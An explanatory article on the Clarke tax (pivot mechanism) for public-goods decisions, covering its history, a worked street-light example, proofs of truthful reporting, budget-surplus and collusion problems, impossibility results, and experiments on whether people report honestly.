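# The Clarke tax for public-goods decisions and why it was never adopted

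## What problem was the Clarke tax meant to solve, and how does it work?

The Clarke tax is a charge on a person whose stated preference changes a group's decision about a shared project. The charge equals the net loss that the changed decision imposes on everyone else. The American economist Edward Clarke proposed it in *Multipart Pricing of Public Goods* (1971) to get people to state honestly what a project is worth to them. Nicolaus Tideman and Gordon Tullock presented it as a better way to make collective decisions than voting in *A New and Superior Process for Making Social Choices* (1976). Economists call the tax together with its decision rule the pivot mechanism. Economics textbooks commonly cover it, but public bodies have never adopted it.

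### The free-rider problem

A public good is something that everyone in a group gets if anyone does, such as a street light or a flood wall. Because people who don't pay still benefit, each person has a reason to understate what the good is worth to them and let others pay for it. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Paul Samuelson set out the conditions for supplying public goods efficiently in 1954, but he did not expect any society to meet them. He wrote that even in a community trained to report its preferences faithfully, any one person could hope to "snatch some selfish benefit" by breaking the rules. Tideman and Plassmann (2016), in *Efficient Collective Decision-Making, Marginal Cost Pricing, and Quadratic Voting*, write that this verdict persuaded many economists to stop looking for a solution.

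Suppose three residents of a lane are considering a street light that costs $300. The light is worth $180 to resident 1, $60 to resident 2 and $70 to resident 3. The total is $310, so the light is worth buying, but the town clerk who has to decide does not know these values and can only ask the residents.

Suppose the clerk taxes residents in proportion to the values they state. If everyone is honest, resident 1 pays about $174. If she says $170 instead of $180, the stated values add up to exactly $300, so the clerk still buys the light and her tax falls to $170. Her neighbours can also save money by understating their values. But if any two of the three understate by $10, the total falls to $290 and the clerk doesn't buy the light.

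Clarke analysed a fuller version of this scheme, in which the government also chooses how much of the good to supply and charges each person a price per unit that matches their stated demand. Even people who don't try to influence one another end up with too little of the good, because slightly understating their demand lowers the price they pay on every unit but only slightly reduces the amount supplied. A person who understates their demand more aggressively can also shift part of their cost onto the others.

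The clerk could instead fix each person's cost share in advance at $100, whatever they say. Each resident then cares about the light's net value, meaning its worth to that resident minus the cost share: +$80 for resident 1, −$40 for resident 2 and −$30 for resident 3. Understating no longer saves anyone money. But if the clerk simply adds up the stated net values and buys the light when the sum is zero or more, residents can exaggerate without paying more. Resident 2 can say −$1,000, and resident 1 can answer with +$5,000. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) compares this failure with majority rule, under which nobody gains by lying but the strength of people's preferences does not count. In the lane, a majority vote rejects the light by two to one, although it is worth more than it costs.

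Bargaining does not solve the residents' problem. In a small group, each person bluffs to lower their own price. Clarke pointed out that in a large group, the cost of reaching unanimous agreement becomes overwhelming.

### Three separate discoveries

The solution was to charge people for the effect of their answers on others. Three economists found it, working on quite different problems.

William Vickrey, in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961), imagined a state agency that buys the whole supply of a commodity and resells it. The agency needs honest supply and demand schedules to find the right quantity, but traders have an incentive to misreport them. Vickrey's agency bases each trader's terms on everyone else's schedules, so a trader who misreports can change the amount traded but only loses by doing so. The agency pays sellers more than it collects from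 buyers, and Vickrey thought it highly doubtful that anyone could justify the expense. Similar reasoning about auctions led him to the rule that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, but he did not apply the idea to public goods.

While writing a dissertation on the economics of water quality, Clarke wondered how to divide the cost of cleaning up Lake Michigan in a way that would also reveal what cleaner water was worth to people. In the School of Cooperative Individualism's *Geoism and the Practice*, he remembered "sitting for hours" over this question. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Edward H. Clarke ’62*, the University of Chicago at first refused him the doctorate because the faculty believed the problem had no solution, but awarded it a decade later.

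*Incentives in Teams* (Theodore Groves, 1973) considers a large organisation whose head makes decisions based on reports from its division managers. A manager may do better for his own division by sending false information. Groves proposed paying each manager his division's own profit plus the profit the head expects from all the other divisions, minus a constant. A manager paid this way wants the head to make the best decision for the whole organisation, so he has no reason to lie.

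Tideman and Tullock noted that Clarke and Groves were unaware of each other's work and of Vickrey's. In 1975, Groves and his colleague Martin Loeb published a procedure for public goods that was equivalent to Clarke's, again without knowing of it. According to Tideman and Plassmann, no one connected the separate lines of research until that year. Economists now group them as the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a family of rules in which each person pays for the loss they cause others.

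### The rule for a yes/no decision

The pivot mechanism is easiest to see when the only choice is whether to build. Everyone knows their cost share in advance and reports a net value, which may be negative. Write rᵢ for the report of person i, and Sᵢ for the sum of everybody else's reports. The decision rule is:

Build if r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≥ 0. Otherwise do not build.

To work out the taxes, the clerk repeats the sum once for each person, leaving that person's report out. If the decision stays the same, the person pays no Clarke tax. If it changes, the person is pivotal and pays the absolute size of the others' total:

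A person pays the Clarke tax only if their report changes the group's decision. Let Sᵢ be the sum of the net benefits that everyone except person i reports from building, after subtracting their shares of the cost. If Sᵢ is zero or positive and the group does not build, or if Sᵢ is negative and the group builds, person i pays a tax of |Sᵢ|. Otherwise, the tax is zero.

With honest reports, the lane comes out like this:

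| Resident | Value of the light | Cost share | Net value | Sum of the others' net values | Decision without this resident | Clarke tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $180 | $100 | +$80 | −$70 | Do not build | $70 |
| 2 | $60 | $100 | −$40 | +$50 | Build | $0 |
| 3 | $70 | $100 | −$30 | +$40 | Build | $0 |

The three net values add up to +$10, so the clerk buys the light. Resident 1 is pivotal because her neighbours would have turned it down without her. She pays her $100 share plus a $70 tax, or $170 in total, for a light worth $180 to her. Her $10 gain equals the light's total value minus its cost.

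Residents 2 and 3 each pay $100 for a light that is worth less than that to them, which leaves them $70 worse off in total. The tax is also $70, but they do not receive it, because compensation would give them a reason to exaggerate their losses. The money therefore has to leave the group and is recorded as a budget surplus.

Resident 2 would not gain by exaggerating his loss. If he reports −$100 and the others don't change their reports, the total becomes −$50 and the clerk does not buy the light. But the other two reports add up to +$50, so resident 2 is pivotal and owes $50. He pays $50 to avoid a $40 loss. A bigger lie would cost him the same $50, and a lie too small to stop the purchase would change nothing.

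Resident 1 also cannot get the light for a lower tax by understating its value to her. Any report of $70 or more gets her the light for the same $70 tax, because her neighbours' reports determine that amount. If she reports less than $70, she loses the light and her $10 gain.

### Why honesty is a dominant strategy

A dominant strategy is a choice that does at least as well as any other, whatever others do. To see that honest reporting is a dominant strategy, take one person with true net value v, and let S be the sum of the others' reports, honest or not. Overstating means reporting more than v, and understating means reporting less than v. There are four possible situations.

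- **The others favour building (S ≥ 0), and v + S ≥ 0.** An honest person is not pivotal and ends up with v. Overstating changes nothing. Understating also changes nothing, unless it goes far enough to stop the project. The person then owes S and ends up with −S, which is no better than v.
- **The others oppose building (S < 0), and v + S < 0.** An honest person is not pivotal and ends up with 0. Understating changes nothing. Overstating by enough to get the project built brings a tax of |S|, which is more than the project is worth to the person.
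- **The others oppose building (S < 0), but v + S ≥ 0.** An honest person is pivotal, gets the project, and keeps v − |S|, which is at least 0. Overstating affects neither the decision nor the tax. Understating either makes no difference or loses the project and leaves the person with 0.
- **The others favour building (S ≥ 0), but v + S < 0.** An honest person is pivotal, stops the project and pays S. Understating affects neither the decision nor the tax. Overstating either makes no difference or lets the project through, and the person then bears a loss larger than S.

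A lie therefore never helps, and a lie that changes the decision costs the liar |v + S|, the same amount that the group loses by making the wrong choice. (If v + S is zero, both decisions are equally good and the lie costs nothing.) Tideman and Tullock say each person has an "entitlement to the consequence of one's abstention". A person can accept the decision the others would have made without them and pay nothing, or change it and pay a tax equal to the others' net loss. Reporting honestly gets each person whichever option is better for them, without having to guess what others will report.

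Osborne and Rubinstein observe that the definition does not require honesty to be the only best answer. Resident 1, for example, would do just as well by reporting +$500. The proof shows that people have no reason to lie, but experiments are needed to find out whether they tell the truth.

The argument also subtracts taxes from values, so it assumes quasi-linear preferences, meaning that a project's money value to a person does not depend on how much money the person has. The light must be worth $180 to resident 1 whether or not she has just paid $70 in tax. Clarke assumed this when he set income effects aside. People must also act alone, since two residents who exaggerate together can cancel each other's tax. Finally, the authority must fix the cost shares in advance, without regard to anyone's reports. Tideman and Tullock extend this condition to reports on earlier projects, because people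 would have a reason to understate again if their report on one project could affect their share of the next.

### Clarke's original version

The yes/no rule is a simplification. Clarke's 1971 paper deals with a good that a group can buy in any quantity, and the tax it describes is a two-part charge.

The authority first assigns each person a price per unit. These prices can be arbitrary, and Clarke suggested that a court might set them, but they must add up to the cost of a unit and must not depend on what people report. Each person then reports a demand schedule, which states how much they would pay for the first unit, the next, and so on. The authority adds the schedules together and keeps buying units as long as the total people would pay for the next one covers its cost.

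To calculate each person's bill, the authority then works out the quantity the group would have bought if that person had submitted no schedule and had just agreed to pay the assigned price for every unit. Clarke called this quantity the person's assigned output. The fixed charge is the assigned price times the assigned output.

The variable charge applies to the difference between that quantity and the one the group actually buys. For each extra unit, the person pays the part of the cost that exceeds the others' stated willingness to pay. If the person's schedule reduces the quantity, the same calculation produces a rebate on each unit given up.

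Suppose the residents of the lane could also buy a second light for another $300. It would be worth $170 to resident 1, $20 to resident 2 and $60 to resident 3. The total is $250, which is less than the price, so they still buy only one.

Without resident 1's schedule, they would have bought no lights, because her assigned price of $100 plus her neighbours' $130 is less than $300. Her fixed charge is therefore zero, and her variable charge for the one light is $300 − $130 = $170, the same as she paid under the yes/no rule.

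Resident 2 now also changes the outcome. If he had accepted his $100 share of each light, the group would have bought both, because his $100 plus the others' $230 covers the second light's $300 cost. His fixed charge is $200. He gets a rebate of $300 − $230 = $70 for giving up the second light, so he pays $130, which is his $100 share of one light plus a Clarke tax of $30. The $30 is what his neighbours would have gained from the second light after paying their own shares. Resident 3 does not change the quantity and pays $100.

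Resident 2's report cannot change his $200 fixed charge, so he can ignore the charge when deciding what to report. The authority calculates it from his assigned price, which it set before he reported, and from his neighbours' schedules. The charge can therefore rise or fall when his neighbours change their reports.

The variable charge for each additional unit is the part of its price that the others are not willing to cover, so he wants the quantity to rise until his own willingness to pay for another unit no longer exceeds that charge. At that quantity, the group's combined willingness to pay equals the price of a unit, which is also where the authority stops buying. Reporting his true schedule gets him this quantity whatever the others report. If he claimed that the first light was worth only $40 to him, the group would buy none, and he would collect a further rebate of $50 but lose a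 light worth $60 to him.

This is how Clarke fixed the tax on stated benefits. Under that tax, a person's answer helps set the price they pay for every unit, including those the group would have bought anyway. In Clarke's scheme, the answer changes their tax only through the units it adds or removes, and they pay the full cost of each such change to the rest of the group.

UC Santa Barbara's *Lectures on Public Goods Mechanisms* contain a modern formula that covers both versions. Let nⱼ(q) be person j's reported value for quantity q, minus j's share of its cost, and let q* be the quantity that the group chooses. Then:

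The Clarke tax on person i equals the highest total of nⱼ(q) that the others could reach at any q, minus the others' total of nⱼ(q*).

Person i's report doesn't affect the first term, and it affects the second only by changing q*. For resident 2, the others' total would be $80 with two lights and is $50 with one, so the difference is again $30.

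## What did Tideman and Tullock claim, and which theoretical objections held?

Economists paid little attention to Clarke's papers at first. Tideman and Tullock attributed this partly to his difficult writing style and partly to the idea itself, which contradicted the intuitions of almost any welfare economist. In their 1976 paper, they tried to explain the idea clearly and extend it. They called it the demand-revealing process and claimed that it was superior to every other method proposed for making collective decisions. They said that no voter acting alone could gain by voting strategically, and that the process would pick the option with the highest total value or come very close. They admitted that it would not defeat well-designed coalitions and that voters would still have little reason to study the options.

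### Three options and Arrow's theorem

The yes/no rule extends easily to longer lists. Each voter puts a money value on every option, and the option with the highest total wins. The Clarke tax works as before. Tideman and Tullock's example has three voters and three options:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | $50 | $0 | $40 | $90 |
| Option B | $20 | $60 | $0 | $80 |
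| Option C | $0 | $20 | $50 | $70 |
| Clarke tax | $30 | $0 | $30 | $60 |
| Net gain from voting | $20 | $0 | $10 | $30 |

Only the differences between a voter's three values matter. Voter 1 would pay $30 to have A instead of B and $50 to have A instead of C. Majority rule picks no winner here, because A beats B by two votes to one, B beats C, and C beats A. A has the highest money total, so it wins when the values are added up.

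Without voter 1, C would beat A by $70 to $40, so she pays the $30 difference. Without voter 3, B would beat A by $80 to $50, so he also pays $30. Voter 2 doesn't change the result and pays nothing.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet four reasonable conditions at once: always produce a consistent group ranking, respect unanimous preferences, compare any two options without regard to the others, and give nobody dictatorial power. The theorem does not apply to the demand-revealing process because voters report amounts of money, which contain more information than rankings. The totals for the options cannot form a cycle, because if A's total is higher than B's and B's is higher than C's, then A's is higher than C's. Without disputing the theorem, Tideman and Tullock said that their process does not fit Arrow's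 assumptions and that it solves the practical problem his theorem raised.

This escape depends on setting income effects aside, as Clarke did. Suppose voter 1 would pay $32 to get A instead of B and $22 to get B instead of C. She might pay only $50, not $54, to get A instead of C, because after spending $22 to move from C to B she is poorer and would spend only $28 more to get A. Suppose a second voter has the opposite tastes and would pay $31 for B over A, $21 for C over B and $51 for C over A. If the authority compares the options in pairs, the cycle returns, because A beats B by $1, B beats C by $1, and C beats A by $1.

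Tideman and Tullock proposed making each voter place all the options on a single scale. This rules out cycles, but voter 1's true comparisons don't fit on such a scale. Tideman and Tullock advised such a voter to guess which option would win without her and to report her comparisons with that option accurately. She should put A $28 above B if she expects C to win, and $32 above B if she expects B to win. Her best report therefore depends on a guess about other voters, which the process was supposed to make unnecessary.

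The same problem arises when a group chooses a quantity, because a person's demand depends on the tax they will pay, and that tax depends on everyone else's demand. Tideman and Tullock replied that the taxes would be too small for this to matter in practice, so their answer depends on the budget surplus being small.

### How large is the surplus?

In the lane example, resident 1 pays a $70 tax to secure a total gain of $10. If the tax money is lost, the three residents together end up $60 worse off than if they had done nothing. Majority rule would have wrongly rejected the light, at a cost to them of only $10.

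Clarke expected the problem to fade as groups grew. He estimated the surplus as a share of the project's cost:

E = (D² / 2) / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of people, and D is the proportion by which each person's value for the last unit differs from their assigned price. With eleven people and a 10% gap, the surplus is 0.05% of the cost, or $50 on a $100,000 project. The formula assumes that D is the same for everyone and that a 1% rise in price always reduces a person's demand by 1%.

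Tideman and Tullock made a similar calculation. A person's Clarke tax is roughly half the change they cause in the quantity, multiplied by the gap between their cost share and their value for the last unit. In a group of N people, they thought the typical gap would be no more than 1/N of the unit price, and they assumed that demand responds fairly strongly to price, with an elasticity of about 2. Each person's tax is then about 1/N of their share of the cost, so the taxes add up to about one person's share. For the whole US federal budget, they estimated a total of around $2,000, or a thousandth of a cent per person.

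Sinn (1986), in *Sufficient Conditions for a Vanishing Clarke Tax*, showed that the surplus shrinks under weaker assumptions, which allow some people to have gaps much larger than 1/N. The surplus becomes a vanishing share of the cost if the relative spread of people's cost shares and that of their values for the last unit both grow more slowly than the square root of the population. Relative spread here means the standard deviation divided by the mean. This assumption seems reasonable for a good that most people use. It fails if the same ten people get all the benefit however large the town becomes, and the surplus then need not shrink.

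All three calculations concern a good that the group can buy in small units, so each person's report changes the quantity only slightly. In a large yes/no decision, usually nobody is pivotal and there is no surplus. But if somebody is pivotal, the tax can be very large. Suppose 10,000 townspeople would share the cost of a $1 million project equally, and one of them values it at slightly more than $1 million while the rest place no value on it. Her report gets the project built, and she owes a Clarke tax of $999,900 on top of her $100 share.

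Tideman and Tullock also argued that economists normally ignore the cost of reaching a decision, that the surplus is such a cost, and that critics who count it should count the costs of other methods too. They suggested that two towns could swap their surpluses, since voters cannot influence the money they receive from the other town. They thought that dividing the money equally among more than about 100 voters would hardly distort anyone's incentives. They also proposed reducing the surplus by hiring an official to set the cost shares and cutting the official's pay as the Clarke taxes rose. The official would then try to match each person's share to what the good was worth to them.

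### Can the group get the money back?

Later economists looked for rebates that would leave the incentives unchanged. Bailey (1997), in *The Demand Revealing Process*, argued that the authority could return the surplus by applying Clarke's idea a second time. The refunds would not match the surplus exactly, but the error would average zero and disappear quickly as the economy grew.

In 2006 the computer scientist Ruggiero Cavallo proposed a related rule. For each person, the authority calculates the smallest surplus that could arise given everyone else's reports, and pays the person an equal share of it. Because people's own reports don't affect their rebates, they still have no reason to lie. The rule works well in auctions, but Apt, Conitzer and colleagues found in *Welfare Undominated Groves Mechanisms* (2008) that it returns nothing in a yes/no decision with equal cost shares.

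In the lane example, the other two residents report +$80 and −$40. If resident 3 valued the light at its full $300 cost, nobody would be pivotal, so the smallest possible surplus is zero and so is his rebate. The other two residents' rebates are zero for the same reason. Apt and colleagues also proved that, with equal cost shares, any rule that has the same incentives and never runs a deficit must collect more than the Clarke tax in some cases if it collects less in others. With unequal shares, there is sometimes a rule that collects less in some cases and never collects more.

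Other researchers accepted higher charges in some cases to improve the worst case. They measured the share of the best possible total that a group is sure to keep, counting either the value of the project or the money saved by not building it. For three people, the best rule guarantees two thirds. Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, presents a rule whose guarantee approaches 100% as the group grows. The rule estimates each person's missing report from the other reports, then estimates the error in that estimate, and so on, with a small extra charge to prevent a deficit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the construction and a first proof, which Guo then reworked.

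The improvement is very slow. By Guo's formula, a group of a million people is guaranteed to keep only about a quarter of the total. A rule that Guo published in 2019 guarantees slightly more than half for a group of any size.

If the surplus is a real loss, voting may be the better choice. In *Why Voting?*, Drexl and Kleiner looked for the rule for yes/no decisions that maximizes a group's expected welfare, counting money that leaves the group as a loss. They considered only rules that make honesty a dominant strategy, treat everyone alike, never run a deficit and leave nobody worse off than if they had abstained. Such rules cannot pay rebates, for the same reason that Cavallo's rule returns nothing in the lane. If the distribution of people's values meets certain regularity conditions, the best rule is a vote with a fixed threshold and no payments. This result holds for groups of any fixed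 size, so it is a serious objection to using the Clarke tax in a committee. It matters much less for a large population if the surplus is as small as Tideman and Tullock expected.

### Coalitions

The proof that honesty is a dominant strategy covers only people who act alone. Suppose residents 2 and 3 agree to report −$100 each. The total is then −$120, and the clerk does not buy the light. The total is still negative, at −$20, if either man's report is left out, so neither is pivotal and neither pays the tax. Together they avoid losses of $70, and resident 1 loses her $10 gain.

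The agreement carries some risk. If resident 3 goes back to reporting his true value of −$30, he still pays nothing, but resident 2 becomes pivotal and pays $50 to avoid a $40 loss. Both men also end up worse off if they have underestimated resident 1's net value. If it is +$150, each of them is pivotal and pays $50.

Tideman and Tullock worked out how the gain from colluding grows with the size of a coalition when a group is choosing a quantity. Each of the coalition's N members reports the whole coalition's benefit instead of their own, so each report moves the quantity N times as far as an honest one. The gain per member is proportional to (N − 1)², so each member of a coalition of eleven gains a hundred times as much as each member of a coalition of two. The gain also rises with the square of the gap between the members' benefits and their cost shares. Tideman and Tullock suspected, but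 did not prove, that coalitions would still find their process harder to distort than most voting methods, especially when several issues are decided at once.

In 1979 Green and Laffont, in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility*, proved that no redesign can remove the problem of collusion. Any mechanism that always makes the efficient decision and makes honesty a dominant strategy for individuals is vulnerable to coalitions of every size from two upwards. The authority can get around this only if it knows who is colluding, because it can then treat each coalition as a single person.

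Green and Laffont's second, more encouraging result is that, as the population grows, it becomes very unlikely that any small coalition can gain more than a trivial amount per member. A coalition has to guess what everyone else will report, and in a large population it will rarely change the decision. The result assumes that members expect the other reports to follow a normal distribution centred on zero.

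It is less clear how small the coalition must be. The paper's introduction gives the limit as the square root of the population, but its conclusion gives the sixth root, which fits the bound in the proof. In a population of a million, the square root is 1,000 people and the sixth root is ten.

Green and Laffont had only informal arguments about larger coalitions. They argued that members would be tempted to leave the work to one another, enforcement would be expensive, and wild exaggeration would be easy to spot. These arguments are weaker when the coalition is a trade union or a business association, which already has members, meetings and ways to enforce agreements.

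### The 1977 exchange

The journal *Public Choice* published a debate about the process in 1977. Groves and Ledyard, in *Some Limitations of Demand Revealing Processes*, listed five problems:

1. It usually wastes resources, because it has to collect a surplus.
2. It can drive some people into bankruptcy.
3. It may be unstable over time.
4. Some individuals can manipulate it.
5. Coalitions can manipulate it, even without income effects.

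The bankruptcy problem arises because the charges ignore what a person can afford. If resident 3 has only $90, his neighbours' reports can still commit him to a $100 share of the light. Individual manipulation is possible only with income effects, because without them the proof that honest reporting is best holds. Sinn later explained that such manipulation could happen when people must report a demand schedule before they know what tax they will pay.

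In their reply to Groves and Ledyard, Tideman and Tullock said that none of the five problems made the process unacceptable. They considered a sixth problem worse, that people have too little reason to work out and report their preferences accurately, but they thought every method of collective choice shares it. This problem also limits their answer on waste. In a large population the Clarke tax is tiny because one person's report hardly affects the outcome, which also means that a person gains almost nothing by reporting carefully.

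Groves and Ledyard offered a mechanism that balances the budget. Each person names an amount to add to or subtract from the quantity of the good, and the authority supplies the sum. Each person pays a fixed share of the cost, plus a penalty that grows as their number moves away from the average of the others' numbers. They also get a refund that depends on how much the others' numbers differ among themselves. With three or more people, total penalties always equal total refunds, so the payments exactly cover the cost of the good.

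In exchange, the mechanism gives up dominant strategies, so a person's best number now depends on what the others say. The outcome is efficient only at a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing their choice while the others keep theirs. Laffont and Maskin (1982), in *Nash and dominant strategy implementation*, call this a considerably weaker standard.

Greenberg, Mackay and Tideman (1977), in *Some limitations of the Groves-Ledyard optimal mechanism*, doubted that the mechanism solved the free-rider problem. People don't know the equilibrium at the start, so they would have to find it by adjusting the numbers they submit in response to one another. That process might never settle, and someone who could predict the others' responses might manipulate it. They concluded that neither the Groves-Ledyard mechanism nor the demand-revealing process was better in every respect. Groves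 and Ledyard answered that nobody had shown the demand-revealing process to be superior either, and called for more theoretical and empirical research.

### Why no mechanism has every property

If people's values can vary freely, no mechanism can make honesty a dominant strategy while always choosing the efficient option and always balancing its budget. Leonid Hurwicz, Green and Laffont, and Mark Walker proved versions of this in the 1970s.

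The proof starts from Green and Laffont's earlier result that only Groves mechanisms meet the first two requirements. These mechanisms pay each person the others' total net value if the project goes ahead, plus an extra amount that doesn't depend on that person's report. The extra amount can be negative, and one way of setting it gives the Clarke tax.

Suppose two neighbours can each report either +$10 or −$10. Let a(+) and a(−) be the first neighbour's extra amounts when the second reports +$10 or −$10. Let b(+) and b(−) be the second neighbour's extra amounts when the first reports +$10 or −$10. If both report +$10, the project goes ahead and each receives $10, so the extra amounts must take back $20. In the other three cases, the payments apart from the extra amounts already add up to zero. A balanced budget therefore requires:

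| First neighbour | Second neighbour | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| +$10 | +$10 | a(+) + b(+) = −$20 |
| −$10 | −$10 | a(−) + b(−) = $0 |
| +$10 | −$10 | a(−) + b(+) = $0 |
| −$10 | +$10 | a(+) + b(−) = $0 |

The first two conditions make the four amounts add up to −$20, but the last two make them add up to zero. The amounts cannot have both totals, so no choice of extra amounts balances the budget in every case.

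Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that any mechanism nobody can manipulate misses the full optimum "virtually everywhere", meaning for almost all combinations of preferences. Hurwicz and Walker (1990), in *On the Generic Nonoptimality of Dominant-Strategy Allocation Mechanisms*, extended the result to a wide class of economies, including ordinary trade in private goods. These theorems establish how often a mechanism falls short, but not by how much. *Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (2016) found that the impossibility is "not too restrictive" when many people take part, which supports Tideman and Tullock's claim about large groups.

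A designer can balance the budget by accepting a weaker incentive to tell the truth. Truth-telling is then the best choice on average for a person who expects the others to be truthful, but it is no longer guaranteed to be best whatever they do. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) recounts that Arrow and, separately, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published an efficient mechanism of this kind in 1979. Some people may also end up worse off than if they had stayed out.

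The Clarke tax can leave people worse off too, as it does residents 2 and 3. If a mechanism must also protect everyone from loss, it cannot even avoid a deficit without further information. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, worked out how much an authority would need to know in advance. With three people, it can avoid a deficit if it knows that any total gain would lie between two thirds of a known figure and that figure. To balance the budget exactly, it must know the exact size of any gain. In the lane, the clerk would have to know before asking anyone that the light would bring a total gain of either nothing or exactly $10.

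## Do people tell the truth when they use it?

Nobody who acts alone can gain by lying under the pivot mechanism, but people may not realise this. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested the mechanism on real people, measuring whether they report their exact values, whether the group picks the option with the highest total value, and whether people end up better off after paying the tax. Success on one measure doesn't guarantee success on the others. In the lane example, resident 3 could report $0 instead of −$30 without changing the decision or his own bill. If the residents are honest, they make the right decision but lose more in tax than they gain from that decision.

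### The first trials

Scherr and Babb (1975), in *Pricing public goods*, reported an early experiment with two proposed pricing systems. Clarke published a comment on it in the same issue of *Public Choice*. Homma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *The pivotal mechanism versus the voluntary contribution mechanism*, cite the experiment as a study of the pivot mechanism but do not consider it well controlled.

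Quesnel's *Experimental Study of Group Decision-Making in Pricing Public Goods* compared a system adapted from Clarke's with a voluntary auction that let people free-ride without penalty. Two groups of 64 people, from different social backgrounds, filled in a questionnaire asking what they would bid in various situations. They bid significantly more under the Clarke-type system, which suggests that it discouraged free-riding. But their bids under that system also varied with group size. If a good is worth the same to a person regardless of group size, an honest bid should not vary this way.

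In *An experiment in the demand-revealing process* (Tideman, 1983), college fraternities used the mechanism to make their own decisions, in groups of 10 to 60. Using it took some time but was not otherwise difficult. The outcome differed from majority rule in about a tenth of the decisions. These differences improved efficiency by 2.25% of the net benefit of making the efficient decisions. The Clarke taxes came to 3.04% of that benefit, so if the tax money was lost, the fraternities would have done slightly better by voting. Tideman expected the tax percentage to fall in larger groups.

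The trial could not show whether members were honest, because only they knew what each decision was worth to them. Many people who used the process liked that it took account of how strongly they felt. Others strongly resisted the departure from one person, one vote.

### Few people report their exact value

Laboratory experiments get around this problem by assigning the values. The experimenter might tell a subject that a project is worth $5 to her, and then pay her $5, minus any tax, if the group approves it. The experimenter can then compare her report with her true value.

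Attiyeh, Franciosi and Isaac (2000), in *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*, gave each subject a positive or negative value for a project and explained the rules. Subjects decided in groups of five or ten without knowing one another's values. Fewer than 10% of their bids were truthful, according to the 2018 working-paper version of Homma and colleagues' study. *Learning Dynamics for Mechanism Design* (Healy, 2005) adds that 13 of the 20 subjects never reported their true value.

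Attiyeh and colleagues found these failures much more costly than expected and could not explain them. They wrote, "we do not believe that the pivot mechanism warrants further practical consideration".

Kawagoe and Mori (2001) offered an explanation the following year. Honesty is only weakly dominant under the pivot mechanism, so in any given situation some lies do just as well. In the lane, the other two residents' reports add up to +$40, so resident 3 gets the same result from any report of −$40 or more. If he reports +$25 instead of his true −$30, he loses nothing and has no way of noticing his mistake. If the others' total had been −$20, the same report would have cost him $50: $30 from a light he didn't want and $20 in tax. To see that honesty is best, he has to consider situations he may never face.

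Kawagoe and Mori tested their explanation by varying how much subjects knew. Some learned only the rules, and 16% of their bids were truthful. Others experienced a variety of true values, and their bids were closer to the truth. A third group also received detailed tables showing what they would earn from each combination of bids. The tables helped a great deal, but still only 47% of this group's bids were truthful.

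### Is weak dominance the reason?

In 2006 Timothy Cason and colleagues compared the pivot mechanism with a rule under which almost every lie costs the liar money. Two members of the team, Saijo and Yamato, describe the experiment in *Secure Implementation* (2007), a paper in Japanese. The team recruited 80 people in Tokyo and at Purdue University in Indiana. Each played eight or ten rounds, with a new partner every round. Subjects saw only tables of what they would earn from each combination of their own number and their partner's, with no explanation of either rule.

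Half of the subjects used the pivot mechanism. The project was worth −6 to one partner and +8 to the other, so the pair should have built it. Each partner could report one of 25 whole numbers. Two of these were dominant strategies, because the true value tied with the whole number next to it. Both partners chose a dominant strategy in half of the 180 pairings.

The other subjects chose a quantity instead of a yes or no. One partner liked a quantity of 12 best and the other liked 17. Each reported a favourite quantity, the pair received the average of the two, and each partner made a payment based on how far that average was from the other's report. Under this rule, lying loses a subject half the square of the lie's size in points, whatever the partner reports. For example, reporting a favourite 4 units too high loses 8 points. Rounding in the tables left a few ties, but both partners told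 the truth in 146 of 180 pairings, or 81%.

This supports Kawagoe and Mori's explanation, although the two tasks differed in other ways. A table in which earnings rise to a single peak may be easier to read than one with large blocks of identical numbers.

Some people seem to ignore the tax. In a Japanese study of how the decision setting affects reports under the pivot mechanism, Soyama and Mori (2007) let subjects report only 3, 9 or 15 and used a spreadsheet to generate the partner's reports. Suppose a project costs each person 11, for a total of 22, and is worth 9 to the subject. If the partner reports 15, an honest subject gets the project and loses 2. A subject who reports 3 stops the project but owes a Clarke tax of 4. If she forgets the tax, she will think that reporting 3 saves her 2.

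Four of the ten students mostly behaved in this way. When the project cost 20 instead of 22, the same lie meant paying a tax of 5 to avoid a loss of 1, and only one student still behaved as if there were no tax. Truthful reports rose from 66% to 82%. The students tried the cheaper project in later sessions, so experience may account for part of the improvement.

Other false reports may be deliberate. In the experiment by Homma and colleagues, pairs of subjects decided whether to build a project that cost 20 and was worth 9 to one partner and 13 to the other. Each would pay 10, so their net values were −1 and +3. If both are honest, they build the project and the high-value partner pays a Clarke tax of 1. The low-value partner can remove that tax, at no cost to himself, by reporting a value of 10 or more. Three of the 20 low-value partners regularly overstated their value.

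Three of the 20 high-value partners often did the opposite and understated their value. This stopped the project, so they earned a point or two less, but their partner avoided losing one point. Homma and colleagues suggest that a dislike of unequal earnings could explain this, though they did not design the experiment to test it. The proof that honesty is dominant assumes that people care only about their own gains.

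### Tables, practice and advice

Soyama and Mori also tested two ways of helping people understand the mechanism. Eleven students worked through four practice calculations before they began. Their reports were truthful 59% of the time when the project cost 22 and 52% when it cost 14, compared with 66% and 74% for students without the practice. The researchers then gave the eleven students payoff tables, and truthful reports rose to 91% at both costs. By then the students had played two sessions, and the groups were very small, so the experiment is weak evidence of the exact size of either effect.

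A town clerk could not print such a table for each resident, because the numbers depend on a value that only the resident knows. But the clerk could tell residents that honesty is their best choice. Masuda, Sakai and colleagues (2019), in *A strategy-proof mechanism should be announced to be strategy-proof*, tried this in a Vickrey auction, which is in the same VCG family as the Clarke tax. Three bidders competed for two units of an item over 25 rounds. Some participants first received written advice that bidding their true values would maximize their earnings, whatever the others did. The advice raised the share of truthful bids from 20% to 47%.

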